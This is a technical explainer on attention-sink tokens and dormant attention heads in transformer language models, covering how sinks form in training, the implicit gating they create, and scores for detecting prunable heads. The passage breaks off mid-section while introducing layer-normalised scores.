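# Dormant attention heads: whether heads that default to a sink token explain why so many heads can be removed

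## Attention heads, sink tokens and what counts as a redundant head

Large language models such as Llama and Gemma are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A model has hundreds or thousands of these heads. On much ordinary text, many of them copy almost nothing, because they attend to the first token of the input, which carries little meaning, and their output is close to zero. A head that behaves this way on an input is dormant on that input, and it is active on an input where it attends to other tokens and produces a sizeable output.

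Researchers have also known since 2019 that they can remove many of a trained model's heads with little loss on standard tests. Perhaps the removable heads are simply the dormant ones. But a head that is dormant on the test inputs and active on others would also look removable, and removing it would do damage that the test doesn't measure.

### What one head writes

A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, the residual stream. Every head adds its output to this vector, and so does every feed-forward layer (the part of the network that works on each token separately). To produce its output for token $i$, a head first computes a score $s_{ij}$ for every token $j$ up to and including $i$, which measures how well $j$ matches what the head looks for at $i$. It turns the scores into attention weights:

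$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Then it takes a weighted average of value vectors, and the layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the residual stream:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h} o_i^{(h)}$$

The value vector $v_j$ is what the head would copy from token $j$ if it attended to that token alone. Papers differ on where they measure it. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) measures the value vector after the head's output matrix has mapped it back into the residual stream, since that is the vector added to the stream. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures a head's output before that step. The output matrix stretches some directions more than others, so a vector's length can differ before and after it, and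 comparing numbers across papers requires knowing which length each one uses.

The softmax turns scores into weights. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to one. Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the weights, so making all the scores low can't switch a head off. If a hundred tokens all match equally badly, each gets 1% of the attention and the head writes the plain average of their value vectors. That average generally isn't zero, and it is unrelated to the head's function.

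A head's attention weights must sum to one, but the head can still output almost nothing if one token always scores high and has a very short value vector. Suppose this token's score is 10 higher than the score of each of 99 other tokens. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the token gets 99.6% of the attention. If its value vector is also a twentieth as long as the others, the head's output can be at most about 5% of an ordinary value vector's length.

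### Sink tokens and their small value vectors

Trained models do contain such tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the observation back to 2019, when different groups described it as "null attention" and as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

The no-op reading comes from *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019). BERT is an early language model that, unlike Llama, lets each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Clark and colleagues recorded the attention of its 144 heads on 1,000 stretches of Wikipedia, each containing two separator tokens that marked the ends of paragraphs. In layers 6 to 10, the separators got more than half of the attention, compared with about one sixty-fourth if attention were spread evenly over all tokens.

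Clark and colleagues speculated that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. In one head of layer 8, for example, the direct object of a sentence attends to its verb, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. Gradients also support this explanation, because from layer 5 on, a small change in the attention to separators hardly changed BERT's predictions. Another possible explanation was that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use. In that case heads should attend broadly over the passage when they process the separator, but over 90% of that attention goes to separators.

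More than half of the attention can have little effect because a head's output depends on the attention weights multiplied by the value vectors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, where they noted that earlier work had focused on the weights, and measured both in BERT. For separators, the rank correlation between the attention a token receives and the length of its value vector was −0.69, so large weights went with short vectors, which largely cancelled their effect. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. This is much better evidence for a no-op than the attention maps were, because it bears on what the head writes.

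Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run language models over endless text while keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. With only the last 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). Keeping the first four tokens of the text plus the last 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues' explanation was that the first tokens supply most of the softmax denominator, so removing them drastically shifts the attention weights on all the other tokens. The first tokens take this role because, in a left-to-right model, more tokens can attend to them than to any others.

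Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence marker, the BOS token, first, and it usually serves as the sink, though an ordinary word in that position can too. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token in LLaMA3-8B has far smaller value vectors than the average of the other tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues had seen the same pattern in BERT, a much earlier model. Guo and colleagues call it value-state drain when a sink token's value vector is small in the heads that attend to it heavily.

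Definitions of a sink token vary. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, treats the mismatch between the large attention a token receives and the little it contributes as the essential property of a sink. This definition assumes in advance that sink tokens contribute little. It seems safer to call a token a sink if it receives a large share of attention while carrying little meaning, and then to measure what it contributes.

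### Pruning and the 2019 results

Pruning means permanently removing parts of a trained network, usually to make it smaller or faster. Two papers from May 2019 made attention heads a target for pruning.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from an English–French translation model one at a time. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder (the half that processes the source sentence) made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. But when they removed many heads together, performance dropped sharply once about 20% of the translation model's heads, or 40% of BERT's, were gone.

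In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) pruned 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model. This lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points on a 100-point scale. They kept training the encoder as they pruned, so the remaining heads could adapt. Heads with recognisable functions, such as tracking syntax, were pruned last.

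The two percentages therefore measure different things. Michel and colleagues measured how many heads a finished model can lose without further adjustment, while Voita and colleagues measured how few heads are enough if the rest of the model can adjust. The gap between single and joint removal in the translation model also matters, because when two heads do the same work, removing either one leaves the test score unchanged, but removing both lowers it. Michel and colleagues allowed for this by describing a head that can be removed without harm as redundant "given the rest of the model".

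Neither paper connected its removable heads to sink tokens. Voita and colleagues did measure each head's "confidence", defined as its average maximum attention weight, but they left out the end-of-sentence symbol because it is "not a real token". A head that put nearly all its attention on that symbol would therefore have scored low, as would a head that spread its attention thinly over the whole sentence. Heads with low confidence tended to be unimportant, but this measure can't be used to tell how many of them were dormant.

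### Four claims about a head

Someone who calls a head redundant may mean any of these:

1. The head attends to a sink token.
2. The head's output is small.
3. Removing the head costs little on some test.
4. The model never needs the head.

Measuring the size of a head's output takes more work than showing that it attends to a sink token, and measuring the effect of removing it takes more still. An attention map is enough to show sink attention, but output size also depends on the value vectors. Measuring the effect of removal requires an ablation, which replaces the head's output with zero or its average and reruns the test. No finite test can show that a head is unnecessary for every input.

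It is easy to confuse a head that attends to a sink token with a head that is redundant. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) defines a "sink head" by two traits, heavy attention to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token and near-zero effect when removed. Sink heads are therefore removable by definition. The paper's experiments, however, also show what happens when heads with high BOS attention are removed one at a time. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, this barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The exceptions were in the early layers of Llama, where accuracy sometimes fell.

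**From sink attention to small output.** This step depends entirely on the value-state drain. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound that makes the dependence exact. If a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention on the sink and its output is no longer than $\delta$, then the sink's value vector satisfies

$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

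where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector in the head. With 95% of attention on the sink and an output at 5% of $V_{\max}$, the sink's value vector can be at most about a tenth of $V_{\max}$. A head that concentrates on a sink and writes little must have a drained value vector there. Nothing forces the vector to be drained, though. In the vision transformer DINOv2-G, Fesser and colleagues found sinks with value vectors under a fifth of the usual length, mostly in early and middle layers, and in deeper layers sinks with ordinary value vectors, through which the head adds much the same sizeable vector to every part of the image. The attention maps of the two look alike.

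A similar split exists in models that take both images and text. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in several model families, the sinks inside an image receive 29% to 77% of the attention to the image but contribute only 3% to 16% of the length of the head's output. In Gemma-4, by contrast, some layers use a sliding window that can't reach the text's sink token. In those layers, the image sinks have value vectors of normal size, and removing their contribution substantially changes the direction of the head's output.

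More attention to the sink doesn't always make a head's output smaller, even when the sink's value vector is short. *Contribution Weights* (2026) shows that this vector tends to point against the average of the other tokens' value vectors, so the two partly cancel, and the output is smallest when the head gives the sink somewhat less than all its attention. At full attention, the output is the sink's value vector, which isn't zero even when it is short.

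Conversely, an inactive head, meaning one whose output is small for whatever reason, need not be dormant. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a head can spread its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors, rather than concentrating it on one sink token, and still output almost nothing.

The most plausible of the steps is that removing a head with a small output does little harm, since a short vector added to a long one changes it little. But if a head adds the same small vector at every position, later layers may have learned to depend on it. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, argue that sink value vectors work this way in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model for video, audio and text. They removed heads one at a time and tested for hallucinations. Removing a head with an average sink attention of 0.78 lowered the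 score on one half of the test by 3.4 percentage points, while removing another, at 0.76, raised the same score by 0.9.

Yoo and colleagues' result may contradict Sok and colleagues' less than it appears to. Their table lists six heads with large effects in one direction or the other, which shows that removing some sink heads hurts performance but not how common such heads are. The two studies also used different models and tests. Yoo and colleagues' result does show that sink attention alone doesn't prove a particular head can be removed.

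Michel and colleagues warned that their results held only for "specific (and rather small) test sets". When they repeated the removals on text from another domain, the effects of removing each head correlated at above 0.5 between the two sets. This is reassuring about the most important heads, but much less so about the rest. For example, on a test made up of sentences without direct objects, the BERT head that links objects to verbs would attend mostly to the separator and seem unnecessary. This is apparent redundancy, where a head seems unnecessary because the test didn't contain the inputs on which the model needs it.

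Sandoval-Segura and colleagues choose which heads to zero separately for each input, so a head zeroed on one input can still be active on the next. Pruning removes a head for all inputs. A model can therefore have many dormant heads on every input but few that could be permanently removed without hurting its performance.

The main question is how far sink attention explains why many heads can be removed with little loss in performance. These heads may be removable because they are dormant, or for another reason, such as other heads duplicating their work. Gu and colleagues found sinks even in a model with 14 million parameters, so sinks aren't limited to large models. But Barbero and colleagues argue that deeper models need more inactive heads, because repeated mixing between tokens would otherwise make their representations too similar. If they are right, and if dormancy makes heads removable,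 the share of heads that can be removed at once should grow with model size.

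## How a head learns to write almost nothing by default

Standard models have no built-in sink token, so the token's high score and short value vector must both come from training. Guo and colleagues designed a task small enough to show how this happens.

### The Bigram-Backcopy task

Each sequence starts with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, followed by characters from an alphabet of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from a small file of Shakespeare. The three most frequent characters, "t", "e" and the space, are triggers. After a trigger, the next character repeats the one just before the trigger, so "at" continues with "a".

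A feed-forward layer can predict what follows an ordinary character, because that takes only the current token and a stored table of probabilities. Copying requires an attention head to fetch an earlier token. Guo and colleagues trained a model with one head and one feed-forward layer for 10,000 steps on sequences of 256 tokens, and it learned to predict almost as well as possible. At a trigger, the head attended to the preceding character. At the 61 ordinary characters, it mostly attended to BOS, which had the shortest value vector in the sequence, though on some inputs a trigger character also served as a sink.

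Zeroing the feed-forward layer raised the loss on ordinary characters almost to the level of random guessing, while copying stayed much better than chance. Zeroing the head didn't change the loss on ordinary characters, but it made copying worse than random guessing. A test that contained only ordinary characters would therefore make this head look useless, although the model can't copy without it.

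Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that works similarly. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS otherwise. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head writes a lot after an apostrophe and very little otherwise. Other heads have messier conditions. One in Llama-2-7B, for example, is active on code and dormant on encyclopedia text.

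### Why the sink and its value vector reinforce each other

In the small model, both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect after about 1,000 steps, but the sink kept getting stronger and its value vector kept shrinking long after that. To explain this, Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which the feed-forward layer already predicts perfectly after ordinary characters, so the head has nothing useful to add there.

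Papers call the raw scores that go into the softmax logits. Let $a$ be the sink's logit at an ordinary character, and let the other $n$ tokens all have logit 0. The head then adds this to the model's output:

$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+n}\,\beta \;+\; \frac{1}{e^{a}+n}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,u_k$$

Here $\beta$ is the sink's value vector, $M_k$ is the number of times character $k$ has appeared so far, $\xi_k$ is the length of that character's value vector, and $u_k$ is the direction that makes character $k$ more likely. The second term favours characters that are common in this sequence, which is noise because the right prediction depends only on the current character.

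Suppose $\beta$ has the same entry for every character. Adding the same amount to every character's output doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so this $\beta$ is harmless and only the noise matters. Once $a$ is large, the noise is proportional to $e^{-a}$. The extra loss grows with the square of the noise, so it is proportional to $e^{-2a}$, and so is its slope. Gradient descent therefore gives

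$$\frac{da}{dt}\propto e^{-2a} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a(t)\approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t$$

Training ten times as long adds about 1.15 to the sink logit, which multiplies the sink's weight relative to the other tokens by about 3.2. The growth slows but doesn't stop, because the softmax never gives the other tokens a weight of exactly zero. Su and colleagues make the same point about large models, where extreme logits keep receiving gradient and keep growing.

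Now hold $a$ fixed and let $\beta$ train instead. It converges to

$$\beta_k = c - e^{-a} M_k\,\xi_k$$

where $c$ is the same for every character. Putting this into the first formula shows that the sink's contribution exactly cancels the noise. When the sink is strong, the correction is tiny and every entry of $\beta$ is close to $c$. If $\beta$ starts out random, it ends at roughly $1/\sqrt{V}$ of its starting length for an alphabet of $V$ characters, which is an eighth for 64 characters. So the prediction is a short and harmless value vector, but not a zero one. The correction also points against the other tokens' value vectors, which fits what *Contribution Weights* measured in trained models.

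The two changes reinforce each other. Moving attention to the sink reduces the noise if the sink's value vector is harmless. When the sink gets most of the attention, any harmful part of its value vector disturbs the prediction at nearly every ordinary character, so training removes it. If training can change both the attention and the value vector, the model is stable once the sink has the same logit at every ordinary character and $\beta$ cancels the remaining noise.

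The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The head's attention pattern is already in place, apart from the sink logit.
- The other tokens' value vectors don't change, and the loss at triggers doesn't count.
- Every character has the same count at every position.
- Training follows the gradient in continuous time. The experiments used Adam, the usual optimiser, which rescales each parameter's updates.
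- The half-log growth holds with the value vector frozen, and the shrinking holds with the logits frozen.

Even with all these assumptions, the theorem doesn't guarantee a strong sink. The stable solutions include every value of $a$, even zero, in which case $\beta$ only has to be long enough to cancel the noise from the other tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and note that in practice their models settle at a fairly large $a$. The assumption about counts probably explains the difference. In real sequences the counts vary between contexts, so a fixed $\beta$ can't cancel the noise in all of them, whereas a high sink logit suppresses it in any context.

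Two later papers fit this reading. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a similar task with triggers, a one-layer softmax model can bring its error close to zero only by putting nearly all its attention on BOS at every position without a trigger. This result is about what the model can express, so it holds however the model is trained. Fesser and colleagues trained a single head on a task where it had to suppress its output under some conditions. The head converged to a sink in every run they tested, although it could also have suppressed its output by spreading its attention so that the value vectors cancelled.

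How far the sink's value vector shrinks towards zero seems to depend on details of the model. When Guo and colleagues trained a version of their simplified model with a trainable feed-forward layer, the vector settled at a sizeable constant. It shrank only after they added another trainable matrix. Presumably the feed-forward layer can subtract a constant, so there is little pressure during training to remove it from the value vector.

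They expect the same mechanism in large models under two conditions. The model must predict well without the head on inputs where the head is dormant, and the other tokens' value vectors must be useful on other inputs, which keeps them from vanishing. A head that was never useful could write almost nothing by shrinking all its value vectors, and wouldn't need a sink. Mutual reinforcement therefore explains heads that are active on some inputs better than heads that are never active.

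### OLMo-7B checkpoints and two variants of the small model

In the one-layer model, the sink logit did grow roughly with the logarithm of the step count between steps 1,000 and 10,000. It then grew faster before levelling off at around 100,000 steps, which the half-log formula doesn't predict.

Guo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in OLMo-7B, a large model whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout training. They ran checkpoints up to step 449,000 on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and examined layer 24, where both the first token and the full stop act as sinks. Average attention to these two tokens rose quickly and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the sinks' value vectors shrank while the first token's logit rose. At the end of training, 128 random tokens placed one at a time after the text all gave the sinks nearly the same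 logit, as the stable solution predicts.

Logarithmic growth is the weakest part of the match. There are only four checkpoints from step 10,000 to step 100,000, and the paper marks logarithmic growth as inconclusive for large models. The evidence is better for strong attention to a first token with an unusually short value vector, since this pattern also developed on 128 short extracts from Wikipedia.

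There is some independent evidence that sinks keep growing with training. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch and counted the heads that gave some early token more than 30% of their attention on average. The share of such heads was 46.0% after 100 billion tokens of training and 63.3% after 200 billion.

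Replacing softmax with ReLU in the small model's attention helps isolate the cause. ReLU turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, so a head can output nothing by giving every token a negative score. With this change, the model reached the best possible loss within 200 steps without the sink logit growing or the value vector shrinking. That result is hard to explain unless the softmax constraint drives the sink.

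The other variant replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimiser. In three-layer models trained with Adam, the BOS token's vector in the residual stream becomes far longer than any other token's. With SGD, this growth disappeared but the sinks remained.

### The sink as a gate

A sink lets a head adjust how much it writes, and a short derivation by Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, shows by how much. Let $\alpha_s$ be the attention weight on the sink. The other tokens share the remaining $1-\alpha_s$, and dividing their weights by this total gives weights $\tilde\alpha_j$ that sum to one. The head's output is then

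$$o = \alpha_s v_s + (1-\alpha_s)\sum_{j\neq s}\tilde\alpha_j v_j \;\approx\; (1-\alpha_s)\sum_{j\neq s}\tilde\alpha_j v_j$$

The equality is exact, and the approximation drops the sink's own contribution because its value vector is short. The sum is what the head would write if the sink weren't there. The factor $1-\alpha_s$ is the implicit gate, which scales the output between nothing and full strength. In terms of the logits $z_j$, the gate is

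$$1-\alpha_s = \sigma\Big(\log\sum_{j\neq s}e^{z_j} - z_s\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The gate is more than half open when the other tokens' exponentiated logits add up to more than the sink's.

Suppose the sink has a logit of 7.55 and 100 other tokens each have a logit of 0. Since $e^{7.55}$ is about 1,900, the sink gets about 1,900/2,000, or 0.95, of the attention, and the gate is at 0.05. If one of the other tokens matches well and its logit rises to 12, it takes about 99% of the attention and the gate opens.

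The gate also opens when the text gets longer, even if nothing matches. With 1,000 other tokens at logit 0, the same sink logit gives the sink a weight of only about 0.66. The head then writes about a third of the plain average of the other tokens' value vectors.

| Other tokens, all at logit 0 | Sink weight at a logit of 7.55 | Implicit gate | Sink logit needed for a weight of 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
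| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 7.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 9.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 12.15 |

Each tenfold increase in length requires the sink logit to rise by another 2.3. At the half-log rate, that increase takes a hundred times as much training. Real models can also lower the other tokens' logits, which works just as well. A logit measures how well a query vector from the current token matches a key vector from an earlier one. In the Llama and Qwen models that Fu and colleagues plotted, the queries cluster near the sink's key, while the other tokens' keys lie far from it. Still, a head that is dormant on short texts may not be dormant on long ones, so it makes sense to measure dormancy at the text length of interest.

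The gate formula relies on the value-state drain, which Fu and colleagues tested by setting the first token's value vector to zero. When they did this only in heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 0.75, the average score over nine benchmarks barely changed, from 70.36 to 70.38 for Qwen3-8B and from 66.91 to 67.09 for Qwen3-14B. When they did it in every head, Qwen3-8B's average fell to 64.10 and its MMLU score fell from 75.42 to 50.27. They call this second drop negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of 25 points on MMLU. The first token's value vector must contribute meaningfully to the output of heads that attend to it less. One minus the sink weight is therefore a good approximation only for heads with a strong sink, and is doubtful elsewhere.

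If a head has several sinks, its gate is one minus their combined attention weight. It can be hard to tell which tokens to count as sinks. A full stop, for example, can attract a lot of attention but also carry information from the preceding sentence. Fu and colleagues suggest looking for tokens that receive high attention and have a short value vector.

Fu and colleagues also propose an order of events for standard attention. The value vector shrinks first, which makes the sink safe to use, and the gate follows. The OLMo curves don't obviously fit this order, since attention to the sinks rose early and their value vectors were still shrinking between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Mutual reinforcement can start with either the attention or the value vectors, and Fu and colleagues allow that the stages may overlap.

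### Surplus attention, over-mixing or massive activations

According to the explanation so far, heads put surplus attention on the sink token, much as Xiao and colleagues first suggested. The ReLU result supports this, and so does an experiment by Sun and colleagues. They gave each head an explicit gate that depends on the current token, and the share of heads with a strong sink fell from 46.0% to 6.4% at the same perplexity.

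Barbero and colleagues look for the benefit in the network as a whole, where they argue that sinks limit the mixing between tokens. They measure mixing by asking how much a small change in the input vector of token $i$ can alter the final vector of token $j$ after $L$ layers, and they prove the bound

$$\left\|\frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}}\right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}, \qquad \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}_{jk}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big(\alpha^{(\ell,h)}_{jk}+\frac{\delta_{jk}}{H}\Big)$$

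The constant $C$ limits how much any one layer can magnify a change. A path leads from token $i$ to token $j$ in $L$ steps, one per layer, and each step contributes the combined attention of all $H$ heads along it. The term $\delta_{jk}$ accounts for the residual stream and is 1 when a step stays at the same token and 0 otherwise.

In a left-to-right model, the first token (BOS) can attend only to itself. Changes in later tokens never reach it, so attention to it can't pass those changes on. If 32 heads each put 95% of their attention on BOS, the attention left to spread changes at that layer totals 1.6, compared with 32 if they all ignored BOS. The bound on how much a change can spread multiplies such terms across layers, so the reduction compounds with depth.

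But this is only an upper limit, so lowering it doesn't prove that the actual mixing falls. The proof also treats the attention weights as fixed, even though changing a token can change which tokens the heads attend to.

To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B a paragraph about Shakespeare and changed "greatest" to "best", which keeps the number of tokens the same. Without the BOS token, the change spread much further through the model's internal vectors, and the attention maps they plotted became smoother.

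This test is weaker than it looks because it uses a single pair of texts and removes a token that the model may depend on for other reasons. In small models that the same researchers trained with BOS always in first position, removing BOS raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on BOS to a similar degree, the test compares a working model with a broken one, which might spread changes more for any number of reasons.

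Their training experiments avoid this problem by varying the context length of models with about 120 million parameters while keeping the total at 5 billion tokens. Sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 and much more common at longer ones, but the final losses were similar. Separately, the bound suggests that larger models have stronger sinks.

A third account starts from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of a few tokens' residual stream vectors. Sun and colleagues trace how these can produce a sink:

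1. The first token attends only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This steers its vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward layer amplifies enormously. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary gets massive activations when placed first.
2. The large values stay in the residual stream until layers near the end cancel them.
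3. Before each attention layer, the model normalises every token's vector, dividing it by its length and multiplying by a constant. If two coordinates are at 1,000 and 4,000 others are around 1, the two large ones account for 99.8% of the squared length. After normalisation, almost nothing else about the token remains.
4. The sink therefore presents nearly the same vector to every head in every text. Its key hardly varies, so a head can learn queries that reliably match it.

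The same constancy should also make the value-state drain easy to learn, since a head only has to map one fixed direction to a value vector near zero.

Massive activations are part of how sinks work in ordinary models. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the first layer of a small multilayer model, the BOS token lost its massive vector and the sink in the next layer disappeared. But sinks can also form without massive activations. Sun and colleagues trained versions of their 7-billion-parameter model with sandwich normalisation, which adds a second normalisation after each block, and with DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately instead of dividing by the vector's length.

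| Normalisation | Largest activation | Heads with a strong sink | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Sandwich, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 92 | 42.0% | 10.0 |
| DynamicTanh | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |

The largest activation falls by a factor of up to 40, while the sinks hardly change or become more common. The SGD variant of the small model also suggests that sinks don't require massive activations. So does Llama-3.1-8B, where Guo and colleagues found heads with sinks in the first attention layer, before any feed-forward layer could create a massive activation. Massive activations seem to be one convenient way to build a sink, but they don't explain why a model needs one.

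A sink needs enough dimensions to keep its key apart from the others. In the models trained by Sun and colleagues, the share of heads with a strong sink rose from 4.1% when queries and keys had 8 dimensions to 46.0% when they had 128.

The three accounts are mostly compatible. Surplus attention explains how a sink helps a single head, over-mixing explains how it helps the whole network, and massive activations explain how the model builds it. A nearly closed gate reduces a head's output and also limits mixing. An explicit gate can limit mixing too, so the explicit-gate experiment doesn't refute Barbero and colleagues. It does count against their suggestion that sinks in particular may be necessary for training on long contexts.

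The over-mixing account conflicts directly with another explanation of sinks over context length. Sun and colleagues found about the same share of heads with strong sinks whether the maximum training length was 256 tokens (42.1%) or 4,096 (46.0%). When they computed the training loss only on positions from 1,024 to 4,096, the share fell to 13.0%, and from 2,048 to 4,096 it fell to 1.2%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby text is enough to make a prediction, so training only on long contexts makes most sinks unnecessary, whereas the over-mixing account predicts that it makes them more necessary.

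Neither result settles this. Barbero and colleagues used much smaller models and a twentieth of the training data, so their short-context models might have developed sinks later in training. Sun and colleagues measured sinks on sequences of 64 tokens. The models with the lowest shares had no training loss on positions that early, and their heads might behave differently further into a text. Measuring those models at position 2,000 and beyond would be a fairer test.

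The accounts also differ on how much removing a dormant head should matter overall, though all of them predict little damage on inputs where the head writes almost nothing. If the sink takes attention that the head doesn't need on only some inputs, the head should matter on others, as its full-sized value vectors for ordinary tokens suggest. Over-mixing could explain why some heads write almost nothing on nearly all inputs, because a deep network may have more heads than it can safely use at once.

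Training could also produce such heads. The gradient reaching the other tokens' value vectors is scaled by $1-\alpha_s$, so a head with 95% of its attention on the sink gets a twentieth of the learning signal it would get with an open gate. A head that closes early may therefore never learn an output useful enough for training to open it again. Fu and colleagues observed that in models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, the gates became more unequal across heads during training and then levelled off. That would fit this explanation, but it doesn't show that the closed heads are useless.

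## Choosing a score to pick out dormant heads

To find the dormant heads in a trained model, a researcher runs the model on a chosen set of texts, scores every head on each text, and sets a threshold beyond which a head counts as dormant. This needs no training. But the texts, the score and the threshold can each change the answer a lot, and papers that report a percentage of dormant heads don't always make the same choices.

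### The sink score and the sink rate

The most common score uses only attention weights. Gu and colleagues take the attention that a head gives to the first token and average it over all $T$ positions in a text:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{i1}$$

This is the head's sink score. The sink rate is the share of a model's heads whose sink score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. For $L$ layers with $H$ heads each,

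$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\big[S^{(\ell,h)} > \epsilon\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A head that spread its attention perfectly evenly would still score about 0.074 on a text of 64 tokens, mostly because the earliest positions have few tokens to choose from. On a text of 3,000 tokens it would score about 0.003.

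Gu and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.3$ and texts of 64 tokens. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to find the best threshold, and they chose 0.3 because it is fairly strict but depends less on text length than higher values do. This threshold is reasonable for detecting whether a head has a sink at all, but it is too low for identifying dormant heads. A head with a sink score of 0.3 gives 70% of its attention to other tokens, so its implicit gate is mostly open.

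At this threshold, the sink rate of LLaMA3-8B is 99%. Barbero and colleagues measured 46% on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative, using a threshold of 0.8. They also used different prompts, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap, but a sink rate means little unless its threshold is reported.

The average also hides how a head's attention to the sink varies within a text. A head that gives the sink half its attention at every position has a sink score of 0.5, and so does a head that is fully dormant at half the positions and fully active at the rest.

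### Six scores and their layer-normalised versions

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Using Attention Sinks to Identify and Evaluate Dormant Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, proposed scoring a head by the length of its output instead. This was the first version of their paper on inactive heads. The later version compares six scores:

| Score | Formula | Suggests an inactive head when |
| --- | --- | --- |
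| Average attention to the first token (the sink score) | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \alpha_{i1}$ | high |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}$ | low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | $\lVert v_1\rVert$ | low |
| Average length of the value vectors | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert v_j\rVert$ | low |
| Output norm at the last token | $\lVert o_T\rVert$ | low |
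| Average output norm | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_i \lVert o_i\rVert$ | low |

The sink score misses dormant heads whose sink is some other token, and it wrongly picks out heads whose sink has a full-sized value vector.

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is low for a head that concentrates on a sink, wherever the sink is, but equally low for a head that copies the previous token at full strength. Sok and colleagues describe "diagonal" heads in Gemma-3-4B, which attend almost entirely to the current token, and suggest that these are redundant because they bring in no context. These heads have almost no entropy, but they still add a transformed copy of the current token's vector to the residual stream, and that copy may be large.

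Neither value-vector score measures attention, but a short value vector at the first token matters only if the head attends there. Average value-vector length is the worse score because it misses the typical dormant head, which has a short value vector at the sink and ones of normal length elsewhere.

The output norm at the last token measures a head's output at only one position. That may suit a multiple-choice test, where the model's answer depends on its prediction at the end. But a head with a small output there could have large outputs at earlier positions, and later layers could use those outputs.

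The average output norm covers every position and combines attention and value vectors as the model does. Like the sink score, though, it can miss heads that are rarely active. A head that writes a vector of length 1 at 2% of positions and 0.02 at the rest averages only 0.04, so a head like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B could look inactive on a text with few apostrophes.

Each score also has a layer-normalised version, which makes twelve in all. It divides a head's score by the average over the $H$ heads in its layer:

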